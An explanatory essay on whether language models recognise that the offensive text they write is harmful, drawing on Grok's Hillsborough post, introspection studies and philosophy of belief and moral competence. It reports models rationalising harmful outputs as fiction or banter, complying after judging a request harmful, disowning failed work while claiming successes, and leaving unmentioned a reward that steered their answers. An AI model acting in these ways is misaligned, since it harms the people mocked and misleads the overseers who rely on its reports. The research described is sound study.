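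Suppose that when users complain, a model apologises for 90% of its cruel jokes but also for 85% of its harmless ones. An apology is only 1.06 times as likely after a cruel joke as after a harmless one (0.90 ÷ 0.85), so it is almost no evidence that the joke was cruel. If the model apologised for only 5% of its harmless jokes, an apology would be 18 times as likely after a cruel one. That would be good evidence that the model can distinguish cruel jokes from harmless ones when challenged, but not that it did so while writing them.

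Another weakness of explanations is that an outsider could often have written them. If another company's model would give the same explanation after reading the same thread, the explanation need not contain any information from inside the model that wrote the joke. The model that wrote the joke may have an advantage, because its internal activity during the writing can still influence its later answers in the same conversation, and an outsider has no access to that activity. Researchers have to test whether models use it.

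### What Grok's defence shows

Grok defended its Hillsborough post as exaggerated banter that was not hate speech under UK law. That defence fails this outsider test because any capable model could have written it from the thread and some general knowledge of the law.

The defence does show that the model could classify text. It classed the post as banter and applied a legal category that depends on whom a text attacks rather than on how rude it is. It could not have done this with only a list of swear words. But its classification left out the false accusation.

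The classification may also have been the best available argument for the side the model was taking, rather than its own assessment. Researchers could check by asking the same model, in separate conversations, to defend the post, condemn it and assess it neutrally. If it argued fluently for both sides, only the neutral answer would be useful evidence of its judgement.

### Planting a thought

To find out whether a model's report depends on its internal activity, researchers need to know what that activity contains. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic dealt with this by planting the content himself, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activity just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about bread", then calculated a pattern for each of 50 words:

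pattern for a word = activity before answering about that word − average activity before answering about other words

Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activity, and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials he added a pattern while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that had already started talking about bread could have inferred the injected concept from its own words.

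Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the pattern was planted at the layer and strength that worked best. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted pattern. To check whether the patterns just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey also added them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

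The model might also have claimed to notice a thought because that let it talk about the word. Lindsey therefore tried a version of the experiment in which a model that noticed nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the planted thought in 18% of 50 trials.

The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the planted concept. This version of the test is closer to ordinary use, since a user who complains about a joke doesn't tell the model what to look for in its own activity.

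### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the case of a model apologizing for its text. He gave a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

He then repeated the test, but planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity before the forced answer. This made Opus 4 and 4.1 accept the word as intentional more often. Planting the pattern later, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. So the models' answers depended partly on their activity before the word appeared, as well as on how odd the word looked in context.

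The model also made up a reason for thinking of bread. A chatbot that says "I meant that as satire" might likewise have intended the line but be giving the wrong reason for it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could recognise longer passages they had not written. They first found questions that a model answered consistently, for example by preferring indie games to blockbusters, then inserted text in the model's turn that argued for the opposite answer. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared, and never denied writing its own text. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of cases in which the researchers had altered its reasoning.

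On programming tasks, some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Gemini, were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 denied authorship of almost everything, including most of its own successful work. If the first pattern also holds for jokes, a model might claim a joke that users liked and deny writing one that drew complaints, regardless of who wrote either joke.

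### Noticing something without knowing what

Other researchers reproduced Lindsey's main result in 2026, but they disagree about what it means. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials. The models noticed planted concepts much more often than they could name them:

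| Highest rate at any layer | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a planted thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named it correctly | 13.9% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then guess what it is. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of it. A model that detected something wrong with a joke might similarly give a stock explanation, such as "it relied on a stereotype", whatever the real problem was.

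Even when a model notices a planted thought, introspection may have little to do with it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they planted no thought and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open-weight models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported a planted thought in these trials too. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, the models still could not reliably tell a planted thought from a manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be detecting anything unusual, including an unusual prompt, but they do not conclude that models cannot introspect.

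Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made guessing harder by planting a concept at one of ten places in a text and asking the model which one. Three small open-weight models chose the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, against 10% by chance, although the researchers had selected concepts the models were good at locating. Partly separate components affected whether a model reported a change and which place it named. Resetting the components that affected reporting could suppress a report even when the others still carried the location.

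A model can contain information about its own state and fail to report it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight open-weight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance. But in the two models for which he had calibrated the strength of the change, a probe detected from the same activity whether he had altered it, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it when its activity had been altered. A model trained for the task answered correctly in all 200 test trials.

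Post-training may also affect what models report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that models' ability to detect planted concepts emerged in post-training, but that removing the patterns associated with refusal improved detection by about 50%. Training models to refuse may also make them more likely to deny noticing anything. So a model's denial that it registered harm is also weak evidence.

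These experiments mostly planted neutral concepts, and a model that can report "bread" may not be able to report that it recognised cruelty. In a more direct test, researchers would strengthen the model's internal pattern for harm while it wrote a harmless joke, weaken the pattern while it wrote a cruel one, and ask each time whether it had noticed anything objectionable as it wrote. If its answers changed with the strength of the pattern rather than with the words of the joke, they would be evidence of what the model had registered while writing.

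### Admitting the harm or explaining it away

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and unlike an apology, this reasoning can influence the offensive text that follows. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,018 examples of reasoning that other researchers had already labelled as at least partly harmful, drawn from four open-weight models. It sorted the 56,931 sentences in these examples into 16 types by what each sentence did. People labelled 691 of the sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set.

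Four of the types are especially relevant to offensive jokes. The examples here are invented, and imagine a request for a joke about people who died in a disaster:

| Type | Example | Sentences found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal suppression | "I should decline, because this mocks the dead, but I'll write it anyway." | 296 |
| Constraint reframing | "A fictional fan is speaking, so this isn't really harmful." | 660 |
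| Performative safety | "I'll warn that this is in bad taste, then give the joke." | 678 |
| Intent rationalisation | "The user must be a comedian trying out material." | 780 |

In refusal suppression, the model accepts that the request is harmful, then overrides that conclusion. If the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, the model judged the harm correctly and complied anyway. This is the closest that written reasoning comes to showing that a model knew it should refuse.

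In constraint reframing, the model concludes that the request is acceptable because it is fictional, educational or hypothetical. Its reasoning contains no judgement that the text is harmful, so the model has no such judgement to ignore. The conclusion may be right, for example when a novelist invents both a disaster and a character who laughs at it. It would be wrong about the Hillsborough post, because the victims are real even if a fictional character makes the false accusation.

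When a model wrongly defends offensive text as fiction, it may be making an honest error, or it may have recognised the harm and be using fiction as an excuse. Researchers could try to distinguish these by making the same request about a real disaster and an invented one. If the model relied on fiction as a reason, it should object more often to the request about the real disaster. If it called both requests harmless because they were "only a story", it either did not register why the difference mattered or was using the phrase as an excuse.

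The two types of reasoning would also call for different training. A model that labels text harmful and writes it anyway needs training that gives that judgement more weight, while one that wrongly uses fiction to excuse the harm needs to learn when fiction justifies such text. Grok described its post as "exaggerated" banter, which resembles constraint reframing, but it did so after users objected, so the description doesn't show how the model reasoned before posting.

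Reframing was more than twice as common as refusal suppression in this collection. But Kakkar and colleagues included only reasoning that had already gone wrong, and most of the requests were unrelated to comedy, so the counts don't show how often models reason this way about jokes. In 70% of the cases that moved on to harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse, so they don't show whether the model recognised the harm.

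### What models leave unsaid

A model may also leave out something that strongly influenced its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a formula to the system prompt that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers note that this behaviour was sensitive to the exact prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often models leave out such influences in general.

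Other studies that Ferrara cites found that models' step-by-step explanations systematically misreport the causes of their behaviour. But on politically sensitive subjects, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes contained information that its final answers left out.

Reasoning that never mentions cruelty is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it. A sentence such as "this is cruel, but the user asked for it" is better evidence that the model did recognise it, though the model may have written the sentence because similar ones are common in reasoning about offensive requests. Researchers could replace the sentence with a neutral one and see whether the model still writes an equally cruel joke. If it does, the sentence probably had little influence on the joke's cruelty.

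### Translating internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that tries to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, without relying on the model's own account. It uses two modified copies of the model. One turns a list of numbers from the model's activity into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate:

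accuracy = 1 − (average squared error of the recovered numbers ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. The tool scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried a good deal of information about the activity. But a description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers encouraged readable descriptions by first training both copies on summaries of text.

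When they used the tool on the "rabbit" couplet, its description for the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. They then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and steered the model with the difference between them. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In the odd-number test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model give odd numbers more often. The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced the model's choices, including a reward it had never mentioned.

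The tool's descriptions can also suggest when a model registered something. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the calculation tool's different result. The descriptions referred to deception only when the model was writing its answer. The researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy while answering, rather than planning to deceive anyone. The same method could help show whether a model registers the cruelty of a joke before it writes the punchline or only afterwards.

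But the descriptions come from a language model, which can make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the model's input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For example, when the input was about Korean historical records, one description included a source that was not in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

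The researchers could check these claims against the input, but they had no equivalent check for claims about what the model was thinking. If a description of a roast included "knows this will hurt the families", that phrase might reflect the model's activity, or it might be a plausible guess from a tool that had detected only the joke's subject. Steering could help distinguish the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing them with other methods. For the rigged calculation, a method that traces influences inside the model supported their reading that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer more than on the rigged result.

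## What would count as knowing that a text is terrible

People disagree about what knowing requires, so even a complete record of a model's internal activity would not settle whether it knew that a joke it wrote was cruel. Suppose a model writes a vicious joke about the victims of a ferry disaster at a user's request. When someone shows the same model the joke in a new conversation and asks for its opinion, it replies that the joke is cruel because it turns the families' loss into entertainment. Most of us would say that a person who did this knew the joke was cruel. Philosophers have several standards for knowing, and the model meets some more easily than others.

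### Saying one thing and doing another

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and a good essay from one of them surprises her more than an equally good essay from a white student. This bias affects her grading.

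Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions, or tendencies to speak, act, reason and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so, skate warily and warn other people. Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in racial equality, so Schwitzgebel calls hers an "in-between" case. It isn't quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't, so an accurate answer has to describe when she acts as if she believes in it and when she doesn't.

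The philosophers Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that people believe what they sincerely judge to be true, even when their automatic reactions conflict with it. Gendler calls those reactions "aliefs". David Hunter puts more weight on behaviour, and Darrell Rowbottom thinks that what people believe in such cases can shift with the situation. If the model's condemnation of the joke counts as a sincere judgement, Gendler's view suggests that the model believes the joke is cruel. Rowbottom's view suggests that it may believe this only when someone asks.

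Writing a cruel joke is consistent with believing that it is cruel, since someone who wants to hurt people may choose a line for its cruelty. Recommending the joke for a condolence card, or describing it as gentle family fun, would conflict with that belief. Writing the joke conflicts with the belief that nobody should write such jokes. The model is therefore like Juliet, whose words and actions seem to conflict, only if it says that nobody should write such jokes and then writes them anyway.

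A model might believe a text is terrible and still have an excuse for writing it. Schwitzgebel accepts that a skater who believes the ice is thin may fail to warn others because he can't see them. A user's request might be a similar excuse, since comedy writers write lines for others that they would never say themselves. But Schwitzgebel adds that excuses must have limits, or we could explain away any behaviour that didn't fit the supposed belief. If a model drops its objection whenever a user asks for a cruel joke, we can learn very little from the objection about what the model will write.

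Juliet's conviction is also conscious, whereas nobody knows whether any experience lies behind the model's condemnation. This matters to Schwitzgebel, who argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that belief includes dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. A system with no experiences could therefore be an in-between believer at best. For such systems he suggests the term "belief*", with an asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. Adapted to the ferry joke, his conditions require that the model:

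- calls the joke cruel when someone asks directly;
- often takes the cruelty into account when it is relevant, such as when choosing a joke for a widow;
- rarely says or implies that the joke is harmless;
- draws obvious conclusions, such as that the families would be upset to read it;
- keeps to this view unless it gets new evidence.

So far, the model in the example has met only the first condition. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 were too inconsistent to have beliefs* on many subjects. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, which element is two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. A model should still be able to change its mind about a joke on learning that the survivors wrote it themselves, but not because someone reworded the question.

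Schwitzgebel also separates knowledge from belief. He imagines Ben, who reads that a bridge is closed but drives towards it the next morning out of habit. His wife might tell him, "You know the bridge is closed." Schwitzgebel agrees with her, because he thinks of knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. Most philosophers who study knowledge disagree, because they hold that knowing something requires believing it. If Schwitzgebel is right, a model that can recognise when asked that the joke is cruel may know it is cruel, even if this knowledge seldom affects what it writes.

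### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. For example, a person playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. On this view, called interpretationism, a probe that detected harm in the model's internal activity would not directly show that the model believed anything. Representationalists hold that a model believes a text is cruel only if it has an internal state that represents the cruelty and helps to guide what the model does.

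Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that language models have internal representations of the world, but leaves open whether they act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. The best evidence that they do comes from models that write software. These models break a goal into steps, run tests and change the plan when something fails, which is hard to describe without mentioning what they believe about the code. But language models get their goals from users, may remember nothing from one session to the next, and can behave very differently after small changes in a prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious problem.

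They suggest two possible answers, which have very different implications for the joke. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent that condemned the joke would then be different from the one that wrote it, so its opinion would be only indirect evidence of what the writer believed. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly treats what a user talks to as tied to a particular conversation, and credits it with "quasi-beliefs".

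The other answer is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour, and that a model can say things it doesn't believe. On this view, the model might have written the joke because one user wanted cruelty and condemned it because the next user seemed to disapprove. To test this, a researcher could present the joke as their own work and say they are proud of it. If the model still calls the joke cruel, a wish to please doesn't fully explain its answer.

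Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are much more confident that models have minds. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands questions, answers them and tells jokes. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about it, and that knowing something involves believing it. They also argue that answering a question is an action, and that actions involve intentions. By this reasoning, a model that reliably identifies cruel jokes knows that they are cruel, and it tells a joke intentionally, though it doesn't follow that it intends to hurt anyone.

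A sceptic will object that the first step assumes what Cappelen and Dever need to prove, that ChatGPT understands anything. They reply that they are offering evidence, not a definition. If we see someone standing over a body with a knife, the possibility that they are innocent doesn't make the evidence weak. This is a good reply to thought experiments like Searle's, which show only that correct answers without understanding are possible. It is less convincing when there is a specific reason for doubt. When a model condemns a cruel joke or apologises for one, it may only be copying what people write in the training text. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems too freely.

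Cappelen and Dever's standard also requires reliability, which one correct answer doesn't establish. The uneven harm ratings in *StereoTales* suggest that a model might know that jokes about one group are cruel without knowing the same about jokes about another.

### Grasping the reasons

People can know that something is wrong without understanding why. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills gave the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat until a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Eleanor believes her friend and may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she hasn't worked out why. Hills argued that moral understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and use the same kind of reason to reach the right conclusion about a similar case.

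A model that had learned only that raters dislike jokes about Hillsborough would be in Eleanor's position, with no basis for judging a joke about a disaster the raters had never mentioned. The model in the ferry example gave the families' loss as its reason, but it should also be able to apply that reason, for instance by objecting less if the ferry and its passengers are fictional. If its answers depend on the swear words instead, its judgement was not based on the reason it gave.

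None of these abilities requires the model to care about the families. Hills's standard therefore leaves out the other half of understanding the harm, which is treating it as a reason not to write the joke. A model could pass every test of these abilities and still write whatever users asked for.

### Whether knowing requires caring

Research on psychopaths, who show little empathy or guilt, might help to answer this. Psychologists have often tested whether they distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, a distinction Elliot Turiel studied in children. Even young children tend to say that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it.

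In 1995 James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not make the distinction, and tended to treat breaches of convention as wrong even without a rule against them. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victims' welfare. One interpretation is that people who don't respond to others' distress never properly learn how harming someone differs from breaking a rule. If so, a model that cared about nobody might also know cruelty only as a kind of rule-breaking.

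But psychopaths who hope for release have a reason to condemn every act they are asked about. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive by telling 109 offenders how many of the listed acts other people considered wrong even without a rule against them. Condemning every act would then no longer look good. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

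The test is also disputed. In 2007 Daniel Kelly and colleagues reported that adults' judgements of some harmful acts, such as whipping a sailor, depended on what the rules allowed at the time. So even people with ordinary concern for others may not give the answers expected on the test.

A researcher could ask a model whether the ferry joke would still be wrong if the law and the platform's rules allowed it. Grok's defence of its Hillsborough post would do poorly on this test because it relied on whether the post met a legal definition. But a model could give the right answer because its training text included descriptions of the test. And if psychopaths can pass without caring, passing wouldn't show that a model cares.

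Motivational internalists have a different reason to think that caring matters. These philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must feel at least some motivation not to do it. On this view, if a model had no such motivation, its statement that the joke was wrong would only be a report of what people call wrong. Internalism may be right about "wrong", but it is less plausible for "cruel", because a torturer can know that an act is cruel and want to do it for that reason.

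### Competence and performance

Researchers can test what a model's moral answers depend on without settling whether it cares. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026). Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that refuses the ferry joke because the request contains a banned word has performed well without showing competence.

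It is hard to tell whether a model knows that a text is terrible, because it may copy the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it. Haas and colleagues call this the "facsimile problem", according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026). They recommend writing new questions to detect when a model is repeating familiar answers. In *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb describe two cases in which an infertile man's father helps the couple have a child. In one, he insists on sex with his son's wife and tells her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. A model that reacted only to the resemblance to incest would condemn both.

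Joshua May, who also co-wrote the paper, described further tests to UAB Reporter (2026). He said researchers should change both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers should also vary the answer format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short reply instead of a choice from a list.

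The control with irrelevant details is essential. Suppose that changing whether the target of a roast has consented alters a model's decision in 60 of 100 requests. If changing the day of the week alters the decision in 55 of the 100, most of the apparent sensitivity to consent is probably just instability. If changing the day alters only two decisions, the model is much more likely to be responding to consent.

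*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five abilities, including identifying the morally relevant features of a situation and recognising when information is missing. A model with the latter ability would ask who a card is for before writing a joke about hospital food. In the paper's experiments, models generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did worse than people when relevant details were mixed with irrelevant ones. A chat thread is more like the mixed scenarios, because relevant details, such as the mention of the widow, aren't marked as important.

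A model can also be competent and still perform poorly. Haas and colleagues start from Noam Chomsky's distinction between what speakers know about their language and how they use it, since fluent speakers still make slips. RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply moral principles, and its follow-up experiments suggested that the answer format and the framing of the task caused a large share of the low scores. One cruel joke could likewise be a slip by a competent model, but that is much less plausible if the model writes such jokes whenever anyone asks. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but says future ones might.

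### Emotion without character

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets a higher standard. Zare accepts Anthropic's evidence that emotion patterns influence what Claude does, and calls this functional emotion. Zare distinguishes such passing states from character, defined as a stable organisation of emotional dispositions. Beyond functional emotion, character requires something at stake for the system itself, a past that continues to shape it, and a model of itself that ties this past to lasting values.

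If the model says it is ashamed of the ferry joke, it may have an active pattern for shame, and that pattern may make its apology more contrite. On Zare's account, though, shame also requires a self whose past and reputation are involved. If nothing from the first conversation affects the second, the model is apologising for a joke it knows about only because someone pasted it in. In Zare's view, giving the model a log of the first conversation would not be enough unless the events in it changed how the model evaluated later requests.

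Zare also uses Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. Suppose two comedians decline to write the joke, one who badly wants to write it and one who has no wish to. Aristotle would call only the second virtuous, although they behave identically. Much of the evidence on refusal suggests that models are closer to the first. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a little extra training made models comply with harmful requests, although they still encoded the harm. Because the models' restraint was so easy to remove, it does not look like part of a settled character.

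A simple equation in the paper separates a bad disposition from a misreading of the situation:

action = π(internal state, estimated context)

Here π stands for the agent's way of choosing what to do. The word "estimated" matters because an agent can act only on the situation as it understands it. Suppose two models have the same dispositions, but one realises that a card is for a widow and the other misses it. Only the second would write the cruel joke, and making that model kinder in general would not fix its error.

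Zare suggests testing for character by disturbing a model's internal activity for a while, then stopping and checking whether the model returns to appropriate behaviour without a reminder. Researchers would compare it with a model that behaved equally well beforehand, but only because of its prompt. A return to appropriate behaviour would show that the model's disposition is stable but not that it is good, since a cruel disposition can be just as stable.

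Zare acknowledges that the case for the three conditions is theoretical. Having something at stake is the most questionable of the three as a condition for knowledge. The lack of a stake may explain why a model's shame would be incomplete, but people can recognise that a joke will hurt strangers without having anything to lose. A thoroughly cruel person has a stable character and may know exactly how much a joke will hurt.

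### Disagreements about facts and about words

These standards require different senses of registering harm:

| Standard | Senses required | Further requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge as a capacity (Schwitzgebel) | Judging | None |
| Knowledge from correct answers (Cappelen and Dever) | Judging | Reliability on the topic |
| Belief as dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | Judging, and acting where the belief is relevant | Conscious experience, for full belief |
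| Interpretationism (Dennett) | Judging or acting, as part of a wider pattern | Beliefs and desires best explain the pattern |
| Representationalism | Encoding that helps to guide behaviour | The right role among other mental states |
| Moral understanding (Hills) | Judging, and grasping why | Applying the reasons to new cases |
| Moral competence (Haas and colleagues) | Acting for relevant reasons | Consistency when irrelevant details change |
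| Good character (Zare) | All four | Stakes, a continuing past and a model of itself |

Many disagreements about whether a particular model knew its text was terrible are factual. The two sides may simply expect different results from tests that researchers can run. These tests can show whether the model still calls a joke about a disaster cruel when researchers reword the question, whether it applies the same reasons to jokes about other disasters, and whether strengthening its internal pattern for harm changes what it writes.

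Others would disagree even if they accepted every result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. Haas and colleagues define competence by what a model's outputs depend on, so a model could meet their definition but not this one. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that existing benchmarks also define moral competence differently and lead to different conclusions about what models can do. A high score on one benchmark and a low score on another may both be correct.

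Whether to call a stable pattern of behaviour "belief" or "belief*" is partly a question about words. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk once it becomes useful enough to talk about what robots believe. But whether a model has conscious experiences is a question of fact that redefining "belief" would not settle, and researchers have no agreed way to answer it. "Caring" raises both kinds of question. It can mean that other people's suffering affects what a model chooses, which experiments can test, or that the model feels something about that suffering, which they can't yet test.

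The choice of words can still affect whom people blame. "It knew" sounds like an accusation, because we judge someone who knowingly mocks the bereaved more harshly than someone who does so by accident. Yet on Schwitzgebel's account of knowledge, the phrase may mean only that the model could have identified the cruelty if someone had asked. In that case, the company that runs the model could have had it check the joke before posting it.
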